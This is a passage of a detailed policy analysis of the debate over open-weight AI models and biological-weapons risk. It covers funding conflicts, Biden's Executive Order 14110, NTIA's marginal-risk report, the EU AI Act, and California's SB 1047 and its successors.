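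The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that the funders or grantees were after money. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and therefore help smaller ones, which did not build such dangerous systems. A rule with a high enough threshold could have that effect, but it would not help a startup that wanted to build on someone else's published frontier model.

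Horizon said it did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI risk or direct them to particular offices. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity. RAND replied that its rules prevented any funder from influencing its findings.

A later Politico report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, dealt more with biology. Raji was angry about a study in which researchers funded by the foundation suggested that chatbots could speed up the development of bioweapons. She said people could "literally Google" everything in it. Two biosecurity researchers said they had seen little or no evidence that present or future models would significantly increase the risk. They asked Politico not to name them because they feared retaliation from groups that funded their employers. Alexander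 Berger, the foundation's chief executive, answered that data on catastrophes is always limited because they haven't happened yet. He said people had also dismissed the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID-19.

The defenders of openness also had money behind them. McNamara wrote that open-source AI could serve people "free from the heavy hand of large capital interests", in a post promoting a letter that a venture capital firm had organised. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told Politico that technologists who disagreed with the effective altruists had no funding or organisations to make their case. This was true of some volunteers, but not of Meta, IBM or Andreessen Horowitz. Asked whom he represented, Casado said that most AI engineers were a "silent majority" who would rather build things than lobby. Clegg argued for the Alliance by saying that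 openness lets more people benefit from AI and work on its safety. Neither statement addresses the conflict of interest, and neither does Berger's point about COVID-19.

These connections are not evidence of whether a language model helps a beginner make a virus, because an honest trial would give the same result whoever paid for it. Two groups also published findings that did not suit the organisations they were connected to. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and then published a trial that found no significant benefit from language models. Kapoor and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, concluded that open models were already making sexual abuse imagery a considerably bigger problem.

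Funding may have more influence on which questions researchers ask. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed people to present problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the centre said its work on large-scale biological threats long predated Open Philanthropy's first grant. If Connell was right, each study could be sound and the studies together could still give policymakers a distorted picture, because nobody was paying for research on the less dramatic risks. The same could happen when a company funds research on the benefits of openness.

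The source of funding also matters more when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with Anthropic's tests in 2023 and the hackathon's checklist. When a trial's methods and results are public, readers can look for mistakes themselves.

### Disagreement within each camp

Some people who worried about catastrophic risks were also critical of the biological evidence, including a SecureBio employee and one of Seger's co-authors. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper that Howard attacked, helped him strengthen the attack. Jack Clark of Anthropic reviewed a draft.

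Many supporters of openness accepted limits. Howard wanted safety checks and public disclosure when people connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Bommasani and colleagues favoured stronger screening of DNA orders. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that joined the AI Alliance, had recently published guidelines recommending against openly releasing the most capable models. Its membership suggests that the Alliance did not require members to believe every model should be open.

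### The coalition in 2026

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published another letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Mistral signed. So did Microsoft, one of the large companies that critics had accused in 2023 of using regulation to shut out competitors. None of the 25 was a university. OpenAI added its name after publication, according to TechRadar.

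The signers asked the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They discussed these risks almost entirely in terms of hacking and argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

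Anthropic did not sign. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said he had never supported a ban on open models and called such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He wanted stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

His doubt applies more strongly to biology, where defences take much longer to build than a software patch. The signers did not mention biological weapons. In 2023 their predecessors could say, with some justification, that there was hardly any evidence to address. By July 2026 there was much more evidence, including the large gains novices had made with AI on written biology problems. Reflection AI, one of the signers, published biological tests of its own model four months later.

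## What the US executive branch and the European Union decided

Neither the US government nor the European Union stopped developers from publishing model weights. President Biden required reports on the largest models and commissioned a study of open weights, which did not find enough evidence to justify restricting them. The EU exempted all but the most powerful open models from some of its rules. The American documents discussed biological weapons prominently, while the European law barely mentioned them.

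### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, nearly seven weeks after Harris and Zuckerberg clashed at the AI Insight Forum. Its main duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The first example it gives is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other two are hacking and escaping human control.

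The drafters accepted one of the main arguments for withholding weights. A model met the definition if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks, even if it had safeguards. The marginal-risk reply had less visible influence. "Substantially lowering the barrier" implies a comparison, but the drafters did not specify whether they meant the barrier for someone with a search engine or for someone with no other source of information.

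Nobody could easily tell which models fitted this description, so Biden set a temporary compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold.

The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. These models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, but some can design new molecules. The lower threshold had little to do with the argument over Llama 2. Papers are text, so the higher threshold would have applied even to a chatbot trained on every virology paper.

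Companies above a threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models did in safety tests. Until the government wrote testing guidelines, companies also had to report any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, but they did not have to run such tests.

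The order gave open developers the same duties as closed ones. It gave officials no power to block a release, so a company could have reported alarming results and still published the weights. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies complained that the definitions were too broad, but no open-weight model is known to have reached the threshold of 10^26 operations while the order was in force, so in practice the reporting duty did not affect the open models of the time.

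Biden's order also required federal agencies that funded biological research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers who screened orders, a measure many defenders of openness preferred. He asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the training, deployment, publication or use of models that might help with biological weapons. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on open weights in general. The order acknowledged that publishing weights could greatly help innovation, but warned that it also created serious security risks, for example because users could strip out a model's safeguards.

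### The public consultation

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA opened its inquiry on 21 February 2024 and gave the public about a month to comment (NTIA, 2024). It asked how the risks and benefits of open weights compared with those of closed models, how open weights affected competition and national security, and whether the government should support or restrict them. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 52 questions and found that most commenters left most of them unanswered.

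She found 326 distinct comments, fewer than the 332 that NTIA reported. Individuals sent 241 of them, about a third anonymously. Companies sent 30, think tanks and university groups 25, nonprofits 17 and trade associations nine.

Most of the comments favoured openness. In Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, the policy writer Dean Ball said he had used language models to estimate that 80% were broadly in favour, though his own impression was closer to 70%. He had not checked the models' count, and had filed a comment himself. Almost all the organisations that wanted to ban or severely restrict open models were AI safety nonprofits.

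One of these was the Center for AI Policy, whose *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) said the government should prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Another was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) accepted that current systems probably did not pose catastrophic risks, but argued that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training or rule out unexpected ones afterwards, and that a release could not be undone.

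The companies that sold closed models did not ask for restrictions, according to Ball. OpenAI thought there was not yet enough evidence of catastrophic risks, though it could not rule them out. This is some evidence against the charge that these companies were using the fear of weapons to eliminate open competitors, although a public comment is only one way of lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz still repeated the charge. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises Andreessen Horowitz's comment and one from the software company Databricks, which wanted to allow open weights "even at the frontier level".

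People who answer a government notice are not a cross-section of the public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 23% of 1,128 people supported open-sourcing powerful models and 47% opposed it. The question mentioned both the argument that openness would spread the benefits of AI and the argument that bad actors might use such models to build biological weapons. The mention of biological weapons probably increased the opposition.

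### A biosecurity centre's case for planning ahead

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) conceded more to defenders of open weights than the warnings of 2023 had. It agreed that marginal risk mattered, cited the RAND and OpenAI trials, and said that current language models did not seem to help substantially with planning an attack. But it called current abilities a poor guide to those of later models.

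The centre gave three reasons. Models were improving quickly, and OpenAI's experts had scored higher with GPT-4 on every measure of accuracy, though not significantly. Nobody had tested how much a model trained on virology papers, or a chatbot combined with a biological design tool, would help. Machines were also taking over more laboratory work, some of which customers could order remotely, so a lack of practical skill might become less of an obstacle.

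Its best example was Evo, an open model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. This wasn't misuse, since these viruses are widely used in gene therapy, but it showed how easily other people can add what a developer leaves out. With 7 billion parameters, Evo was also too small to meet Biden's definition.

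The centre wanted policy to focus on models that could substantially help someone recreate an extinct pandemic virus or make a new one. It asked the government to consider whether narrow export controls might be justified in future, but did not ask for a general ban.

### NTIA's report of July 2024

NTIA had settled on marginal risk before the consultation closed. Six days before the deadline, its head, Alan Davidson, told a Washington audience that the agency had already learned the importance of measuring open models against closed ones and widely available information. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), this became a test with three conditions:

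1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future releases and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

To count as marginal, a risk had to meet all three conditions. Kapoor and colleagues had compared open models with either closed models or existing technologies, but NTIA required both comparisons. If open and closed models gave an attacker equal help, the risk would not count as marginal, however large, and any remedy would have to apply to both kinds of model.

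Under the third condition, a series of releases could add up to a serious risk, as Wallace and colleagues later warned. NTIA partly anticipated this when it wrote that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist, but it did not explain how regulators should count the accumulated risk.

On weapons, NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" compared with information on the internet. This was a victory for the open-source side, but the claim was stronger than the evidence. The trials by RAND and OpenAI had not found significant uplift, but neither could rule it out. NTIA had written shortly before that the comparison with search engines "remains unclear". In the web version of the chapter, NTIA's *Public Safety*, the footnote to the uplift claim cites no trial and gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's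 protein-structure model AlphaFold.

NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Restrictions on publishing weights "should require significant evidence of risk". The agency suggested watching closed models for early warnings, because open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". Ball estimated it at 12 to 18 months in 2024. The estimates from 2026 range from three to eight months, though they come from different methods.

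An appendix illustrates what kind of evidence might justify limits on weapons grounds. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The table shows when restricting models, including open weights, would be among the options:

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
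|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In most of the "yes" cases, officials could restrict the materials instead. NTIA meant the table as an example of its method, so the exact entries matter less than the question behind it. Better scores on written problems, like those of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, would not be enough alone, because officials would need to know whether a person could actually make the weapon. The example never restricts models that help only people with doctorates, although many biosecurity experts now worry more about skilled attackers than about novices.

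NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. Evidence of danger might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous model, and the government could not yet monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively.

Aaronson thought the consultation was like "talking to a brick wall", because NTIA did not summarise the comments or show how they had influenced its advice. This criticism is mostly fair, but the agency did cite some comments in its footnotes, including the Johns Hopkins comment on Evo, and noted that commenters generally agreed with the marginal-risk approach.

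### The EU AI Act

The European Union agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

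A model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer can argue that a model is safe despite its size, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category. The law does not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but the developer must reduce the risks it finds and has few ways to do so after release. The legislators recognised this in the preamble and stressed the need for early notice of planned open releases.

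The EU threshold is a tenth of Biden's. These figures for three open-weight models come from their developers' published numbers and the same rule of thumb:

| Model | Training operations | Above EU threshold | Above US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek V3 was about as capable as Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the computing to train, because it used only a small part of its network for each token. A compute threshold can therefore miss a strong model with an efficient design, and some of the most capable open models have had such designs.

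Bioweapons seem to have mattered little in the negotiations over these rules. The preamble lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among many others, including accidents, disinformation and discrimination. The criteria for adding smaller models to the systemic-risk category include a model's size, benchmark results and number of business users, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon. The marginal-risk argument hardly appears either. The legislators justified the open-source exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

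Industrial interests had a much clearer influence. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France had Mistral, which published its weights, and Germany had another promising startup, Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, campaigned against strict rules. The final rules were binding, but the heaviest duties applied only above a threshold that Mistral's published models had not reached. Even so, President Macron complained a few days after the deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

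### From the revocation to the rules of 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted the export of advanced closed models' weights. The Commerce Department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report on a 2026 order with some similar tasks. The revocation ended the reporting duties before the Commerce Department had made them permanent, and NTIA's monitoring plan lost its main sponsor. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI put new closed models under stricter safeguards against biological misuse, which was the kind of early warning NTIA had wanted the government to watch for.

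On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that rivalled some of the best American ones. Competition with China became much more important in the American debate. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped to draft after joining the administration. The plan called for leading open models "founded on American values" and said such models had geostrategic value. It left the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer". Under the plan, the government would help startups and academics get computing power, and NTIA, which had recently studied whether to restrict open models, would encourage small businesses to use open models.

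The plan also warned that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens, but it did not link this danger to the publication of model weights. It proposed government tests of frontier models and mandatory screening by suppliers of DNA to federally funded institutions. This approach was close to what Bommasani and colleagues had recommended in 2023. Progress on screening was slow, and officials missed the 90-day deadline that Trump had set in May 2025 for replacing Biden's screening framework.

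The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The law gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, and gave developers until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission interpreted the open-source exemption narrowly, excluding licences that restrict use once a company has a certain number of users. A model under terms like those of Llama 2, which set the limit at 700 million monthly users, would therefore not be exempt.

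Biology became more important when experts wrote the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the law. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the law. The code also applies the logic of marginal risk to the theft of weights, exempting developers from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

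## Whether the split damaged SB 1047 and later laws

In August 2024 California's legislature went further than President Biden had by passing SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very large AI model, open or closed, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would help cause a catastrophe such as a biological attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Open-source organisations, investors and well-known academics had campaigned against it, so it is the best available test of whether the 2023 quarrel over bioweapons damaged later attempts to regulate frontier AI. The quarrel probably did some damage, but the bill's rules on liability and altered models did more. Newsom's stated reasons had little to do with biology or open weights.

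### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had overstated what the MIT classroom exercise showed.

The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million in computing. The March version also covered any model likely to do about as well on common benchmarks as one above the threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This wider definition would have caught models with efficient designs, but small developers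 would have struggled to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

Even Llama 3.1 405B was trained with only about 40% of that computing power, so open developers worried about the next generation of models.

The bill defined a "critical harm" as any of four things. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The second and third were cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a model acting largely on its own, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The fourth was any other harm of similar severity.

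Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Starting in 2026, the developer would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. If that computation cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. A court could also award damages. Esvelt's group had wanted developers to pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. SB 1047 was milder because a careful developer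 would not have violated it.

### How amendments changed the bill for open developers

During the summer, legislators twice rewrote the provisions that mattered most to open developers. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows the 18 June amendments marked up.

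| Provision | Early June 2024 | After the June amendments | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, with an obscure exception for open licences | The original model, and derivatives the developer controls | Only models the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuner takes over responsibility | Above 25% of the original training computation | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
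| Harms people could cause anyway | Excluded unless the model made them significantly easier | Excluded if the model's information was publicly accessible | Excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere |

The shutdown rule, known as the kill switch, caused the most alarm. Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so requiring this would have amounted to a ban on open weights. The June amendments mostly removed the problem, and the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy". But the June wording still referred to "a covered model" without specifying whose. The August text limited the rule to models controlled by the developer.

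Responsibility for altered copies was harder to settle. Under the June text, Meta would have been responsible for other people's fine-tuned versions of its model unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. They cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth as many.

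In August legislators added the $10 million limit, which Wiener presented as a concession to open source. It reassured people who adapt models, because hardly any of them spend that much, but it did not help the original developer, whose model a stranger might alter for the $200 that Esvelt's group had spent on Llama 2.

The August wording also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a $200 alteration would have fallen outside it. Elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, which it defined to include the removal of safeguards. A court would have had to decide whether a company takes reasonable care when it publishes the weights of a model whose refusals anyone can remove in an afternoon, and open developers had good reason to worry about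 how it would rule.

The marginal-risk reply had more success in SB 1047 than in Biden's order. The earlier text applied a fairly pure version of the test, counting a harm only if it would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee's staff thought this too generous. They pointed out that if a robot went on a stabbing spree, its maker could argue that a person might just as easily have picked up a knife. The replacement test applied only to information. Under it, Zuckerberg's answer to Tristan Harris, that anyone could find the instructions online, would have become a legal defence if an ordinary person really could find them. It is less clear whether that defence would have covered a model that explained scattered research papers to someone who could not have understood them alone.

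### The votes and the campaign

The bill passed its early stages easily. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition grew over the summer. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 the next day.

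By mid-June, 39 organisations had registered their support for SB 1047, including the state council of the Service Employees International Union, several AI safety groups and a few startups. The 19 registered opponents were nearly all business associations, including one for companies that rent out traffic barricades. None was a university or open-source organisation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The lists leave out people who objected publicly without registering, but they suggest open-source groups were slower to organise against the bill than trade lobbyists.

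In July, Fortune (2024) named LeCun, Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator among the opponents of SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) later counted Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress among the opponents.

Both sides published letters and articles in August. Li (2024) warned that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not foresee and deprive students of models to study. Bengio (2024) replied that it would protect consumers and innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a long legal critique. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Wiener to set the bill aside for further study. *Response to Your Letter Regarding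 California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) disputed several of her claims and called safety and innovation complementary. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) then urged the speaker of the Assembly not to pass the amended version.

### What the opponents objected to

These are the objections in the four most detailed statements against the bill:

| Opponent | Weapons | Liability for misuse | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
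| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Already illegal | Yes | Yes |
| Li, 6 August | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Little evidence of harm | Yes | Yes |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Better to control physical tools | No | No |

Liability and the kill switch each appear in three of the four. Only Lofgren's two letters address the claim that AI might help people make weapons, and neither mentions the trials by RAND or OpenAI.

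Shorter statements fit the same pattern. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in June that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block harmful uses. A Meta vice president quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) said the bill would jeopardise the open-source models that startups rely on and impose standards that did not exist. The Software and Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association mentioned innovation, the economy and national security in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024).

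A coalition of technology groups did dispute the threat directly in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). The groups quoted the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and called these harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but the bill was meant to prevent the first case. They also cited research finding that language models cannot learn new skills independently. That finding is somewhat relevant to whether AI could escape human control, but not to whether a person could learn something dangerous from it.

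### The quarrel over biology as a cause

If the events of 2023 had turned open-source developers and academics against laws like SB 1047, opponents would probably have cited those events. We would expect complaints about the exercises without control groups or about sponsors who had exaggerated, with the loudest coming from people who had argued about biology before.

There is some evidence that the split damaged SB 1047. Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, citing the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. She also cited NTIA's advice against restricting open weights, published a week earlier. She and Eshoo cited Mozilla's 2023 joint statement. The open-source side's work from the previous year therefore reached Congress and then Sacramento through the footnotes of people with influence over the governor.

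Distrust of the sponsors had also carried over from the 2023 dispute. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of groups with ties to effective altruism (EA) that supported the bill. Fortune's reporter noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. But this distrust concerned money and predictions of human extinction at least as much as biology. The Assembly staff opened their analysis with a letter in which AI company employees mentioned extinction, and none of the three supporters they quoted mentioned biological weapons. Because supporters said so little about biology, opponents had little reason to discuss it.

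Li's article is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. She was an academic defending open models, the sort of person the quarrel should have alienated, but she did not mention weapons. She complained that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Academics as a group did not turn against the bill either, since Hinton and Bengio backed it.

A weaker version of the explanation is more convincing. It attributes the damage to a lack of good experiments, which politer arguments in 2023 would not have fixed. In the summer of 2024 the published trials had found no significant uplift, and Anthropic's worrying results were still mostly secret. This made it easy to call the danger hypothetical, as the eight members of Congress did when they told Newsom that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios". Lofgren could hardly have written her sentence about the evidence if RAND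 had found a large effect.

### Liability and altered copies as a cause

Another possibility is that open-source developers would have opposed these duties whatever threat the bill named. If so, we would expect them to have made the same complaint about proposals unrelated to biology, and to have objected less once legislators removed the duties.

Developers had already protested at the senators' June 2023 letter about spam and fraud. Howard attacked licensing before the Senate held its hearing on bioweapons, and Bommasani and colleagues criticised the liability rules in the Blumenthal and Hawley framework. The letters against SB 1047 repeated the liability argument with little change.

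The wording of SB 1047 supports the same conclusion. If Wiener had deleted the clause on weapons, the bill would still have covered cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models. Every objection to its provisions on liability, shutdown and altered copies would still have applied.

Some of these objections were wrong about the bill's text. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the June amendments had limited the definition of a developer to people who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The firm also said that three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these three were trained from scratch. Li wrote as if the kill switch applied to downloaded models, seven weeks after the committee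 had restricted it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) accused opponents of distorting the kill switch, the meaning of perjury and which developers the bill affected.

The amendments did not win over Lofgren and Eshoo. They acknowledged that Wiener had made "great improvements" and dropped the complaints about liability and the kill switch that had filled Lofgren's first letter, but they still opposed the bill for other reasons. They argued that Congress should control the physical tools needed to make weapons, and that Californians could download altered models published in another state.

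In practice the two issues are hard to separate. In her first letter, Lofgren acknowledged that the risks of publishing dangerous models might justify the precaution, but said current evidence suggested otherwise. Whether a developer's liability for a pandemic looks reasonable or like a pointless cost depends on whether one thinks the model could help cause a pandemic. Still, the people who had something to lose wrote mostly about the cost. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener believed his amendments reflected the open-source community's concerns, which were about fine-tuning and control.

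### Companies, Congress and the governor

Neither explanation accounts for the veto, because the bill's opponents lost in the legislature. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The final votes for SB 1047 were enough in the Senate but six short in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years, so the decision was Newsom's. If he acted for his own reasons, or to please companies with no stake in open weights, he should have shown little interest in either side of the 2023 dispute when he explained the veto.

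In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned neither open-source models nor biological weapons. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting.

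The argument about small models is good, but it supports a broader law. Some of the models that most worried biosecurity researchers were small. Evo, the open model that someone had retrained on viral proteins, was far below the threshold. Newsom also opposed waiting for proof of harm, and said California had to act before "a major catastrophe" occurred. In the same message he insisted that any rule rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. His position was somewhere between Seger's and Kapoor's, though there is no sign that he had read either.

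Newsom's veto message may not give his real reasons. It began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many of those companies had asked for a veto. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sold closed models, both opposed the bill. OpenAI called for federal regulation instead in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment, it had also argued that a bill about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons dealt with national security and belonged in Washington. OpenAI thus used the weapons clause against the bill without disputing the danger. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce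 Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024).

OpenAI's opposition also counts against the theory that closed-model companies wanted such laws to suppress open competitors. Anthropic was more favourable. After Wiener accepted some of its proposed changes, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Opposition from national politicians also made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) described their intervention in a state bill as unusual. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* noted that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was among the opponents. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive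 California AI* (2024)).

Academics probably influenced Newsom as well. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked Li to lead a group to propose new safeguards, and his complaints about arbitrary thresholds resembled hers. By then she also ran a startup that had raised $230 million, so she had a commercial interest as well as an academic one. She had not based her argument on biology.

Business opposition and Newsom's judgement therefore seem enough to explain the veto. Open developers and their allies objected mostly to the liability rules. The 2023 dispute contributed some citations and some of the distrust, but it is hard to find anyone whose position it changed.

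### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener wrote this bill too, drawing on a report from the group that Li led with two colleagues. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2023 Stanford brief, was one of the report's lead writers. The report favoured transparency and outside testing, and said that the evidence linking AI models to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had grown since the veto.

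New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It was closer to SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
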